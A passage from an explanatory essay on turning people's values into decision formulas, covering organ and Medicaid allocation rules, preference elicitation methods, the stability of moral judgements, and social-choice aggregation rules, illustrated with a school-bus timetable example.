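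Federal lawyers objected that residents' prejudice against disabled people might have influenced the ranking through the survey, which would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. The commissioners disagreed but removed the survey results. A legal right thus limited how much the public's stated values could influence the ranking.

A revision completed in 2006 replaced the 17 categories with nine and gave each a number, from 100 for maternity and newborn care to 1 for inconsequential care. The commission combined this number with scores for suffering, effectiveness and other attributes. Oregon had therefore moved from giving categories near-strict priority to weighting them heavily, and a highly effective treatment in a lower category could now rank above a less effective one in a higher category.

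The list saved less than its designers had hoped. DiPrete and Coffman cite an actuary's estimate that the funded part cost about 90% as much as the whole list, because much expensive care ranks high. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project*, the funding line has not moved since 2012, and the federal government has told the state to stop using the list by 1 January 2027.

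### Kidneys and the patient's age

The UK liver score undervalued young patients because it ignored survival beyond five years. In the 2000s, the US transplant network developed a kidney score called Life Years From Transplant, which counted a patient's whole remaining life. It subtracted the predicted years on dialysis from the predicted years with a transplant, adjusting for the lower quality of life on dialysis. Critics complained that this score disadvantaged older patients. A 30-year-old who stood to gain 15 years would outscore a 65-year-old who stood to gain five.

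Defenders of a score that favours the young can argue that it treats whole lives equally, because everyone is young once. Opponents argue that a 65-year-old has as strong a claim to her remaining years as anyone else has to theirs. More data on survival would not settle this disagreement. The network gave up the score partly because of age discrimination, but also because critics found its predictions too weak and the score hard to explain.

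In 2011 the network suggested matching most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, but dropped this too because of concerns about federal law on age discrimination. Under the policy that took effect in December 2014, the 20% of kidneys expected to last longest go first to the 20% of patients expected to live longest after a transplant. Age is still one of four factors in that estimate, but the policy confines most of its effect to that 20% of kidneys.

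### The price of a limit

A limit of 2,000 early starters leaves B and C, and B is cheaper. A limit of 1,000 leaves only C, which costs $6m a year more than B and cuts the share of teenagers who start at 8:00 or later from 80% to 40%. The district hasn't stated how much it would give up to avoid an early start, but its choice of limit implies an amount.

The *shadow price* of a limit is how much the best available score would improve if the limit were one unit looser. With three timetables, the best score improves in jumps. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 1,499 children saves nothing, but raising it to 1,500 saves $6m.

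The cost of meeting the limit changes more gradually if the district can run B in some zones and C in others, with all results proportional to each timetable's share of the district. The cheapest way to meet a limit of 1,000 early starts would then be to run B in two-thirds of the district and C in the rest, for $46m. Each extra early start allowed would save $4,000, which is also the price per child at which a weighted formula switches between B and C. In this setting, a limit has the same effect as an unstated weight, and the solver can calculate that weight.

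The $4,000 includes only money, because that is all the objective counts. Under the district office's full formula, tightening the limit from 2,000 to 1,000 lowers the best score from 0.675 to 0.100. At the office's weights, that drop is equivalent to losing about $9.6m a year, mostly because the full formula also counts the teenagers' loss.

The case for limits is that adding up values allows many small gains to outweigh a grave loss to a few people, as the cysts outweigh a life. Families protected by a limit don't have to win that protection again whenever fuel prices rise.

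But a limit can lead to more deaths. Baron and Leshner asked people about a vaccine that would prevent 1,000 children from dying in an epidemic but would itself kill 100. A rule against any programme that kills a child would block the vaccine, and 900 more children would die. The same could happen on a smaller scale in the district if $6m of street lighting and crossing guards would prevent more injuries than the later start.

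Publishing the shadow price would at least show parents what they are giving up. The experiments on taboo trade-offs suggest presenting it as the lighting and guards the money could buy, since a price per child alone is likely to offend.

### When no option meets every limit

Suppose the district sets three limits: at most 1,000 early starters, a cost of at most $46m, and at least 60% of teenagers starting at 8:00 or later. A and B break the first limit, and C breaks the other two. The solver finds that no solution exists. To find out why, the planners remove one limit at a time. They learn that the limit on early starters conflicts with each of the other two, which are compatible with each other.

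Before anyone relaxes a limit, the planners should look for more options. The mixture of B and C has 1,000 early starters, costs $46m and gives 67% of teenagers a late start, so it meets all three limits. If the zones share too many buses for this mixture to work, the district must relax at least one limit.

The district could choose the timetable that comes closest to meeting the limits. B exceeds the limit on early starts by 500 children, while C costs $4m too much and falls 20 percentage points short for teenagers. Comparing these shortfalls requires weights, which the limits were meant to avoid. Alternatively, the district could rank the limits, keeping legal and safety requirements and loosening the budget first. Ranking them brings back strict priority, and the taxpayers who wanted the budget limit should have a say in the order.

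### Between adding and forbidding

A *weighted power mean* makes very low values harder to outweigh without forbidding them outright:

V = (Σ wᵢvᵢʳ)^(1/r).

When r is 1, this is the weighted sum. As r falls, low values pull the score down more. As r approaches 0, the formula becomes the weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the values together after raising each to the power of its weight. As r goes to minus infinity, V becomes the lowest single value. With the district office's weights of 0.6 for cost, 0.1 for early starts and 0.3 for teenagers, the scores are:

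| r | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weighted sum) | **0.900** | 0.675 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | **0.810** | 0.672 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 0.656 | **0.670** | 0.000 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | **0.669** | 0 |

The office's choice switches from A to B when r falls to about 0.26, so choosing r is another value judgement. In the geometric case, A scores 0 because its value for early starts is 0, and no saving can make up for that.

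But A's value is 0 only because 6,000 early starts was the worst level among the three timetables. If the analyst had set the bottom of the scale at 6,200, A would have a value of 0.03 for early starts and an overall score of 0.71, ahead of B's 0.67. Adjusting the weights for the longer range would correct a weighted sum, but here it only lowers A to 0.70. The district would therefore have to set zero at a level that people would refuse however large the saving. It would have to do the same for the other attributes, since C also scores 0 because of its $50m cost, which nobody has called unacceptable.

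## Asking people what they value, and how far to trust the answers

A formula with the right attributes and limits still needs numerical weights, and few people can supply them. A mother may be sure that she prefers timetable B to A without knowing whether her weight on early starts is 0.4 or 0.7. Similarly, according to Vayanos and colleagues, housing officials in Los Angeles can choose between two policies for allocating homes to homeless people but find it very hard to set out all their preferences. In a *pairwise comparison*, an analyst therefore shows a person two options, asks which one she prefers, and works out which weights could have led to that answer.

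### What an answer rules out

With straight value curves, timetable B scores 0.4 less than A for cost and 0.2 less for teenagers, but 0.75 more for early starts. If the mother prefers B, her weights must satisfy

0.4·w(cost) + 0.2·w(teenagers) < 0.75·w(early starts).

Because the weights add up to 1, the possible combinations form a triangle with a corner for each attribute. The inequality draws a line across the triangle, and her answer rules out everything on one side, about 49% of the area.

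Suppose she also prefers B to C. This rules out another 7% of the combinations, those that give early starts nearly all the weight. B is the best timetable for every combination that remains, so the district can recommend it to her after two answers. But early starts could still have any weight from 0.21 to 0.76, so the district can't predict what she would think of next year's timetables.

### Choosing the next question

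An analyst who wants to learn the weights themselves can base each question on the centre of the range of weights that still fit the earlier answers. After the mother's first answer, that centre is about 0.22 for cost, 0.52 for early starts and 0.26 for teenagers. The analyst invents two timetables that would tie at those weights. For example, the two could be equally good for teenagers, but one costs $6m more and has 1,500 fewer young children starting early. Whichever the mother prefers, her answer rules out about half of the remaining combinations of weights.

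*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses a refined version of this method. It stops when the region is so small that all the weights in it are nearly the same. One careless answer could permanently rule out a person's true weights, so the method moves each line back slightly and takes "I prefer B" to mean only that B scores no more than 0.01 below A. People can also answer "too close to call". These measures protect against a slip between two nearly equal options, but not against a misread question.

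*Minimax regret* starts from the decision instead of the weights. An option's regret is how much worse it is than the best alternative. Boutilier and colleagues imagine an adversary who looks at all the value functions that fit the person's answers and picks the one that makes the recommendation look worst. The system recommends the option whose worst-case regret is smallest.

| Largest possible regret | Before any question | After she prefers B to A | After she also prefers B to C |
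|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| B | **0.40** | **0.25** | **0** |
| C | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The analyst can stop asking questions here because B's regret has reached zero. In a larger problem, the analyst stops once the worst regret is low enough to accept.

Boutilier and colleagues compared several ways of choosing questions. "Halve largest gap" reduces uncertainty evenly and has the best theoretical guarantee. "Current solution" concentrates on what affects the present recommendation and did much better in practice. Their experiments focused on questions about gambles, but the timetables suggest why the result might also hold for pairwise comparisons. If the mother says she would pay $6m to spare 1,500 children, B's largest possible regret is still 0.25. If she is asked to choose between B and C, either answer settles the recommendation.

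The basic version of minimax regret does not protect against wrong answers. Vayanos and colleagues add some protection by allowing for errors up to a limit, set to exclude very unlikely mistakes. They also show how to choose all the questions in advance, for interviewers without a computer, though they advise adapting each question to the earlier answers where possible. Such surveys typically ask about ten questions, to avoid tiring people.

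Bayesian methods give each set of weights a probability and revise it after every answer. A common assumption, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes in a more general form, is that people usually choose the option they value more but are less reliable when the two are close:

P(chooses B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(B) − V(A)))).

A higher β means more reliable choices. Suppose the district sets β at 10 and thinks a parent is equally likely to have the weights of the district office, parents of young children or parents of teenagers. If she prefers B to A, those probabilities become 7%, 76% and 17%, respectively. Later answers could still reverse this shift, so one mistaken answer does limited damage.

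B now has the highest expected score, 0.745. If the district could learn for certain which weights were hers, the expected score of its choice would rise to 0.783. No further question about her weights can therefore raise the expected score by more than 0.038, and the district can reasonably stop if that gain doesn't justify the effort of asking. The drawback is that these results depend on the starting probabilities and on β. Zilberstein and colleagues add that Bayesian methods generally give no worst-case guarantee.

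### What 26 people wanted from heart transplants

The current US policy for adult heart transplants sorts patients into 68 ordered groups by medical status, blood type and distance from the donor, then ranks them by waiting time within each group. The transplant network is considering a points score for hearts like the one for lungs. To set the weights in the lung score, it asked people to compare patient attributes. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked about the results of a whole policy, because they consider those results the goal and the points only a means to it.

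Clinical experts helped choose the six outcomes. In one sample question, option B would give each donor heart 0.7 more years of life than option A and prevent 692 deaths a year on the waiting list. It would also mean 95 fewer transplants within a year of listing, and 55 fewer for patients from disadvantaged communities. Small differences in the other two outcomes favoured B. The options didn't have to be achievable by any real policy, so the weights would still be usable if medical practice changed.

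The first phase of questions made up to 30 cuts near the centre of the remaining weights. In the second phase, the program started with millions of imaginary outcomes, each the favourite of somebody with a particular set of weights. It drew a small sample, asked the participant to rank it by comparing pairs, and used her ranking to drop every outcome that could not beat the sample's winner. If she prefers X to Y, she must also prefer X to any outcome that differs from X in the same direction as Y, because a weighted sum counts every step in that direction equally. Cutting alone can stall before the region of possible weights is small enough, whereas the second phase has a known limit on the expected number of questions.

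In simulations with six attributes, cutting alone took up to about 50 questions and the sieve alone took more than 100. Choosing questions at random had not finished after 250. The combined method needed nearly as few questions as the fastest rival, and its error was 30% lower than that rival's when the simulated answers contained mistakes.

All of this assumes that people's values fit a weighted sum. The assumption is partly practical. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if people could have any preferences in which more is better, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome for just two people could grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

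Twenty-six people finished, answering 39.8 questions on average (range 17 to 74). Each then answered ten more random questions to test the weights. The weights predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding the 12 answers of "too close to call", which the weights could predict only if both options scored exactly the same. The figure rises to 91.2% if wrong predictions count as correct when the two options score within 0.1 of each other. That margin is generous, since the study's best policy outscores the current one by only 0.133.

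Thirteen participants had also explained some of their choices in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues had three language models predict these participants' test answers from the explanations and their earlier answers. The weighted sum got 82.3% right. The language models got between 65% and 73%, or up to 79.2% when they also received the weights as a hint. The models could have picked up thresholds and exceptions that a weighted sum misses, so their lower accuracy is some evidence that the weighted sum does not miss much. But the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers out of 130, and the models (GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-6 Luna and a small Mistral model) were not the strongest available in late 2026.

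### How the policies scored

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights and used them to compare policies on real records of patients and donors from April to December 2019. The "greedy" policy gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in years of life. The optimised policy uses a neural network trained to imitate the allocation that would have been best, in hindsight, for January to March 2019. The last column shows the best possible result with perfect knowledge of the future.

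| Result | Mean weight | Current | Greedy | Optimised | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on the list without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year of listing | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
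| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Score ÷ score with perfect foresight | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The ratios in the last row depend on where each scale starts, which is partly arbitrary. The share of the possible improvement over the current policy that each alternative achieves is a more reliable comparison. The greedy policy achieves 77% and the optimised policy 84%.

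About nine-tenths of the optimised policy's gain over the current one comes from years of life, and the greedy policy achieves that gain without anyone being asked what they value. The 26 participants' answers added the last 0.011 of the score, almost entirely by raising transplant rates for the two disadvantaged groups by 5.4 and 3.3 percentage points. At the participants' weights, this is worth about half a year of life per heart. The gain is small overall, but it goes to people whom the greedy policy passes over.

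The jump from 4.5 to 10 years of life also needs some caution, because these figures are predictions and the study appears to use the same survival models to pick the patients and to score the result. If it does, the optimizer's curse would inflate the figures for both new policies more than that for the current one.

Hearts would travel 121 miles further on average than they do today. At the mean weights, one more year of life per heart outweighs about 540 extra miles, so the added distance barely affects the score. The current policy would come out ahead only if the weight on distance rose from 0.04 to about 0.54, so a moderate error in that weight would not change the result. A more serious concern is that average distance may be the wrong attribute. A donor heart lasts less than four hours outside the body, and the lung score had problems with distance for practical reasons that volunteers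 could hardly have known about. Surgeons might well ask for a hard limit on travel time.

The volunteers came from academic communities. More than half had doctorates, and 16 of the 26 were 35 or younger. Zilberstein and colleagues report their age, education, ethnicity and region, but not whether any of them had heart disease or worked in transplantation. They note that 26 is comparable to the number of large US transplant centres, but that does not make the volunteers representative of the centres' staff or patients.

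Another 22 people gave up after an average of 8.3 questions, and the researchers removed them from the study. Some were probably bored, but if others left because they could not make such trade-offs, the remaining sample makes people's values appear to fit the formula better than they do.

### Asking the same question again

Nearly a quarter of the test answers contradicted the weights, and the study can't show why. The formula may have been wrong for those people, or their answers may change from day to day. Researchers have to ask the same question more than once to tell which.

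*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people answer the same moral question consistently, using choices between two patients who both need the one available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. In the larger of two experiments, with 52 people, answers to the three easy repeated questions almost never changed. On the three controversial ones, people departed from their own usual answer between 12% and 14% of the time, compared with about 40% if they had answered at random. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to any of the six.

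Careless clicking explains little of this. Participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice.

Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on 73%, so people were more consistent with themselves than with each other. Fitting a model to 60 answers creates some disagreement even when the person is perfectly consistent. Simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule reached 89%, so real people were less consistent than a fixed rule.

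*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found much the same. It followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. The models fitted to their answers also became slightly less similar as more time passed between sessions (a correlation of −0.12). Models trained on people's own answers made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for those who changed most than for those who changed least.

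Some participants relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case a designer should trust their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Their choices fit both explanations, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone which answers an AI system should follow, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

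These participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and parents might answer more consistently about their own children's mornings. But the sessions covered only two weeks, and answers might change more over the year that a school timetable lasts.

In both studies, people changed their answers most often when the two patients scored about equally under their own weights. This makes it harder to elicit weights with few questions. A question with an obvious answer rules out few possible weights, so efficient methods ask about near-ties, which people answer least consistently.

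### Preferences that people construct when asked

Some psychologists think people often have no stored preference for a question to uncover. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic for the view that people construct preferences from their reasons and values when they have to choose. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments on "preference reversal", many people preferred a bet with a good chance of a small prize to one with a small chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the second bet. Asking for a choice and asking for a price led them to construct different rankings. A school district could likewise get conflicting rankings if it asked some parents to choose between timetables and others to put a price on an early start.

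Interviews show some of this construction happening. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues asked 20 Americans to talk through choices between kidney patients. Four changed their minds about whether an attribute mattered while explaining it. One said that a patient's working hours should not count, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some of them said more information might change their answer. Most liked the idea of giving each attribute a weight, but could say only which attributes mattered more, not by how much.

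Ten of the 20 used thresholds or other rules that a linear formula cannot represent. Several considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because they thought losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it approached five years, when they believed the risk of death on dialysis became serious. Others counted children only if they were young.

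The interviewers take this as evidence against linear models. It counts more against straight lines than against value functions in general, since a curve can represent a threshold and an extra term can represent an interaction. The weighted sum also predicted most test answers in the heart study, where the attributes were averages over thousands of patients and such thresholds may matter less. Keswani and colleagues reply that predicting people's answers is not enough, because people may refuse to trust a system that reaches those answers in a way they would not recognise, and one interviewee said so.

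The reasons behind a choice also affect what someone will want when circumstances change. Suppose two mothers both prefer B to A, one because of the unlit bus stop and the other because of her son's sleep. A pairwise comparison records the same answer for both. If the district then puts up a street light, the first mother may be happy with A, but the second still won't be. *Beyond Preferences* argues more generally that a preference ranks one option above another but leaves out why, so it is a poor guide to choices nobody has asked about yet.

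The paper also argues against treating all inconsistency as random error, as the formula with β does. People systematically misjudge small probabilities and respond to the wording of a question, so asking more questions with the same wording will not average these errors out.

The paper proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, negotiated by stakeholders, rather than anyone's preferences. For a timetabling system, parents and drivers might agree that no family's bus should change without a term's notice, or that the same routes should not get the earliest start every year. Such standards would address some objections that no choice of weights can. But the district would still have to choose among the timetables that meet them, and people would still have to say what they care about. The paper accepts learning from preferences for narrow tasks in which people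 are willing to weigh their values against each other. Choosing a bus timetable seems to be such a task for many parents, though not for those who have a limit they won't trade away.

### Making a recommendation from uncertain answers

The simplest remedy for unstable answers is to ask again on another day. If a parent gives her usual answer 86% of the time and her lapses are independent, the majority of three answers will match it about 95% of the time. Repeating all 40 questions would be too much to ask, given how many people gave up on the heart survey. But for parents of young children, only B and C score close together, so only that choice needs repeating. Boerstler and colleagues also think a single session can be enough when preferences are clear, but not for close decisions about something as important as a kidney.

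When the repeated answers disagree, the analyst should keep a record of the disagreement. On one of the controversial kidney questions, a majority of 52.9% favored the first patient, but people departed from their own usual answers 14% of the time. Reporting that the public prefers the first patient would overstate this result. Boerstler and colleagues point out that some people who switch may be indifferent between the two patients, although the result still matters to the patients.

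The system can also recommend an option that does well under all the weights that remain plausible. Vayanos and colleagues designed their method to do this, and applied it to housing policies that differ in fairness, efficiency and how easily people can understand them. They choose the policy with the best worst case, measured by either its value or its regret, so officials don't need exact weights, which they may not have.

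If the district takes this caution too far and keeps too many implausible weights in play, it will end up with a compromise designed around preferences that no real parent holds. For example, minimax regret recommends B before anyone has answered a question, and B's regret of 0.40 at that stage comes from a hypothetical parent who cares only about money.

Unstable answers matter much less, though, when one option wins across a wide range of weights. In the heart study, the average combined weight on the two disadvantaged groups would have to fall from 0.19 to about 0.04 before the greedy policy beat the optimised one, so the average could be quite wrong without changing the result. But participants' weights varied widely, and anyone who gives those groups almost no weight would still prefer the greedy policy.

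## Combining the values of people who disagree

The heart-transplant study averaged 26 people's weights into one set. An average is an *aggregation rule*, which turns several people's values into one ranking or choice. Other rules can give a different result from the same values. In the school district, the office, parents of young children and parents of teenagers score timetable A at 0.900, 0.300 and 0.900 respectively, B at 0.675, 0.745 and 0.775, and C at 0.100, 0.700 and 0.100.

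| Rule | How it scores a timetable | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (V₁ + V₂ + V₃) / 3 | 0.700 | **0.732** | 0.300 |
| Worst-off group | the lowest of V₁, V₂ and V₃ | 0.300 | **0.675** | 0.100 |
| Product (Nash) | V₁ × V₂ × V₃ | 0.243 | **0.390** | 0.007 |
| Majority vote | number of other timetables it beats | **2** | 1 | 0 |
| Borda count | points for each place in a ranking | **4** | **4** | 1 |

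In a Borda count with m options, each group gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second and so on, so the three options here get 2, 1 and 0.

A wins a majority vote because two of the three groups prefer it to B, but the vote does not account for how strongly each group prefers its choice. The office would lose 0.225 by accepting B and the parents of teenagers would lose 0.125, while the parents of young children would lose 0.445 by accepting A.

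### What the rules assume about comparing people

Averaging treats the range from 0 to 1 as equally important to every group, so a gain of 0.1 counts the same for a family as for an office. No survey answer has established that the range is equally important to them. If it mattered 22% less to parents of young children than to the other groups, A would rank first.

The worst-off rule, or maximin, compares levels across groups, so the district must know that a group at 0.300 is worse off than a group at 0.675. The rule also ignores gains to everyone except the worst-off group. Suppose the office scored a fourth timetable at 0.67 and both groups of parents scored it at 0.95. That timetable would lose to B because the office scored it 0.005 lower.

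Multiplying the scores requires weaker assumptions, because doubling all of one group's scores doubles every timetable's product and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the ranking does depend on where each group's zero point is set. In the bargaining solution that John Nash published in 1950, each score is the gain over what that party would get if the talks failed. Suppose the district would then keep its present timetable, which the office and the parents of teenagers score at 0.6 and parents of young children at 0.2. The products become 0.009 for A and 0.007 for B, so A wins. Nash's rule therefore favours groups that would lose little if the talks failed.

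Majority voting and the Borda count use only rankings, so they avoid comparing how strong different people's preferences are. But the Borda count treats every step down a ranking as equally large.

### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if three assumptions hold: each person ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, society does the same, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every person is. The theorem does not determine the weights, so it supports adding people's utilities but does not show that they should be weighted equally.

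Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that society must rank uncertain prospects by expected utility. Suppose a hospital has one liver and two equally sick boys who need it. The boys' expected utilities add up to the same total whether the hospital gives the liver to the first boy or tosses a coin, since exactly one boy lives either way. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both boys a chance.

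Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that Harsanyi's utilities measure how well off people are, because the utilities come from choices between gambles. The cautious district office's utility is the square root of its value score, so timetables A and B have utilities of 0.95 and 0.82, compared with value scores of 0.900 and 0.675. Its caution about gambles narrows the gap without changing how much good either timetable does the office. Anyone who wants to use Harsanyi's theorem to defend a sum of welfare has to answer Sen's objection.

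### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem concerns rules that use only rankings. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) summarises it as a conflict between three conditions. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group should too. The group's ranking of X and Y should depend only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). No single person should dictate the result. With three or more options, no rule can meet all three conditions and also turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking.

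The Borda count violates independence. Suppose the planners add timetable D, a slightly worse copy of C that every group ranks just below it. The points become 6 for A, 7 for B, 4 for C and 1 for D. B now wins outright, even though no group has changed how it ranks A and B, and no group would choose D.

Majority voting can fail to give a consistent ranking. If parents of teenagers preferred C to A and A to B, one majority would prefer A to B, another would prefer B to C, and a third majority would prefer C to A.

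Critics of the theorem have rejected different premises. Sen rejected the restriction to rankings, since the theorem does not apply to a rule that can also compare people's gains or levels of welfare. Duncan Black showed that majority voting avoids cycles if the options lie along a line and people like each option less the further it is from their favourite. The three groups' actual rankings fit this pattern, with A at one end and C at the other, so the district has no cycle. Donald Saari, who defends the Borda count, rejects independence because it discards information in the rest of each person's ranking.

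### Who gets a say, and how much

Treating the three groups equally is a decision about weights. If the office and the parents of teenagers split the remaining weight equally, B has the best weighted average only when parents of young children have more than 28% of the total weight.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, point out that people whom a system affects more may deserve more than an equal say. They add that a system that ignores everyone also treats everyone equally. They want stakeholders to decide democratically how much weight each person's values get, for example through a council that takes expert advice, though someone still has to choose the council.

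An early project let stakeholders decide this for themselves. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends donated surplus food to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers often allocated donations by convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the neediest areas would be fairer but would mean longer drives for volunteers.

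The 23 participants were charity staff, volunteers, donors and staff of recipient organisations. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in travel time, poverty rate, recent donations and other factors. The researchers then fitted a model, a weighted sum of these factors, to each person's answers. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. Ten of them said the fitted model represented them better, and five chose their own rule. One of the five trusted his rule more because he had thought it through, although it predicted 76% of his answers and the model predicted 90%.

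*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reported roughly 90% accuracy for the food-donation models. In the later study, the fitted models averaged 83% on 50 new questions, and the hand-written rules averaged 78%.

For each donation, each participant's model ranked all the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. A dispatcher then saw the top twelve and made the choice. All but one of the participants thought the weight of a vote should depend on the voter's role. On average they gave 46% of the weight to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Even the donors gave themselves little weight, since their involvement ends when the food leaves their premises.

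In a replay of past donations, the combined models chose needier recipients than the dispatchers had, without making journeys longer overall. Lee and colleagues also report that participants trusted the result and considered it fair. However, the replay cannot show whether volunteers would have accepted the drives the models chose.

The people who eat the food had no vote. For privacy reasons, the charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought these people knew too little about the delivery process to weigh its effects on others. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. These staff know their clients, but they also have to store and hand out whatever arrives, so their interests can differ. Three employees of the charity shared 46 votes, about 15 each. If all eight recipient organisations' models voted, each would have three votes. The 23 participants who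 answered a demographic survey had an average household income of $65,700, and 22 of them were white.

A district faces the same difficulty with families who have not moved in yet, or parents who don't read the language of the survey. Leaving them out gives their values a weight of zero. An advocate or a reserved share of the votes would give them some influence, but the advocate's guess about their values could be wrong, and they couldn't correct it.

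### A minority that loses every time

A district may use its formula for many decisions, and a group that narrowly loses the first may lose all the others. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, study this problem for formulas that rank options by a weighted sum. They treat each person's weights as an arrow, with one coordinate per attribute. If options are spread evenly in all directions, two people agree on a share of comparisons equal to

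(180° − the angle between their arrows) / 180°.

Suppose 60% of voters want one thing and the other 40% want the exact opposite on every attribute. The average of their arrows points the same way as the majority's, so the minority loses every comparison. The *angular mean* minimises the sum of squared angles to the voters' arrows instead of squared distances. Here it lies 72° from the majority's arrow and 108° from the minority's, so it picks the majority's preferred option in 60% of comparisons and the minority's in 40%. Baharav and colleagues prove that under this assumption about the options, the angular mean always gives each group of voters with the same weights at least its proportional share of agreement over time.

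The choice of rule made almost no difference on real data, because people disagreed much less than this. When 19 of the food-donation models had equal votes, all five rules the researchers tried matched the least satisfied voter's preferences in about 58% of comparisons. The results differed noticeably only when the researchers increased disagreement, for instance by keeping just the two attributes that divided people most. When they did this with data from 404 people who had judged kidney patients, the average gave the least satisfied person 0.3 times a proportional share, and the angular mean gave 3.3 times.

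However, one person in 404 is entitled to only 0.25% of comparisons, so 3.3 times that share is still less than 1%. A proportional rule can help a 40% minority a lot, but it can do very little for a parent whose values nobody shares.

### Letting the system choose the rule

*Beyond Predictions* proposes a framework that treats the choice of rule as an optimisation problem. One model predicts the outcome of each action, and a separate model for each stakeholder predicts how much that stakeholder would value it, from 0 to 1. The system tries several rules, including the average, the worst-off rule and the product. It scores each rule on measures the user picks, such as profit, accuracy and equal treatment of demographic groups, and keeps the rule with the highest weighted total.

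Vineis and colleagues tested this on two sets of records. In the first, the system could grant a loan, grant a smaller one or refuse, and the stakeholders were a bank, an applicant and a regulator. In the second, it decided which infants should receive home visits, and the stakeholders were a healthcare provider, a policymaker and a parent. In the lending test, rules that served a single party or relied only on predictions tended to do well on accuracy but worse on equal treatment. Better predictions raised accuracy and profit without comparable gains on the other measures.

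The researchers invented the stakeholders' values and added random noise to them, so the tests show how the rules behave under values that real borrowers or parents might not recognise as their own.

The framework also brings back the original problem when choosing a rule, because someone has to decide how to weight profit against equal treatment. It rescales each measure from 0, for the worst rule tried, to 1, for the best. Adding one very bad rule to the list can therefore change which of the others wins, much as changing the scale for teenagers changed the best timetable.

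### Incentives to exaggerate

All the results so far assume honest answers. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a companion to Arrow's, shows that if at least three options can win, then under every voting rule except dictatorship a person can sometimes get an outcome she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

The district's office could do this under the Borda count. If it placed B last instead of C, A would have 4 points, B 3 and C 2, which would break the tie in favour of A. Under the average, the office could claim to care only about cost. Its scores would become 1 for A and 0.6 for B, and A would win by 0.733 to 0.707. If parents of young children responded by claiming to care only about early starts, B would win again. The district would then know less than before about what either group wants.

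Using the median offers some protection against exaggeration when people are choosing a single number. Suppose the office proposes a limit of 6,000 early starts, parents of teenagers propose 2,000 and parents of young children propose zero. The median is 2,000 and the average is about 2,667. If the office raises its figure to 12,000, the average rises to about 4,667 but the median stays at 2,000. When the median is used, someone who wants the limit as close as possible to her own figure cannot gain by exaggerating it. Bachmann and colleagues recommend medians for setting the thresholds that an AI system must meet before an organisation uses it. The method does not extend easily to choices among whole timetables.

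Vineis and colleagues instead derive a bound on how far the system's overall score can fall if a coalition of stakeholders distorts its answers by a limited amount. They leave several constants in the bound unspecified, so it doesn't yet give a figure for any real system. The bound also doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate.

Honest people can suffer too if an organisation uses their answers against them. For example, a district bent on saving money might ask each family for the earliest start it could tolerate, and then assign exactly that. Families who answered would have done better to stay silent. Bachmann and colleagues propose treating an AI system as a *social choice function*, a rule that turns stated preferences into one outcome. Their paper reports no experiments, but it suggests a practical test, which is to run the system with and without a person's answers and count how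 often answering gives her a result she likes less. A system with a hidden objective may fail this test, but a plain sum of honest scores always passes, because adding her scores can only move the choice towards something she prefers.

### Regions that would do better alone

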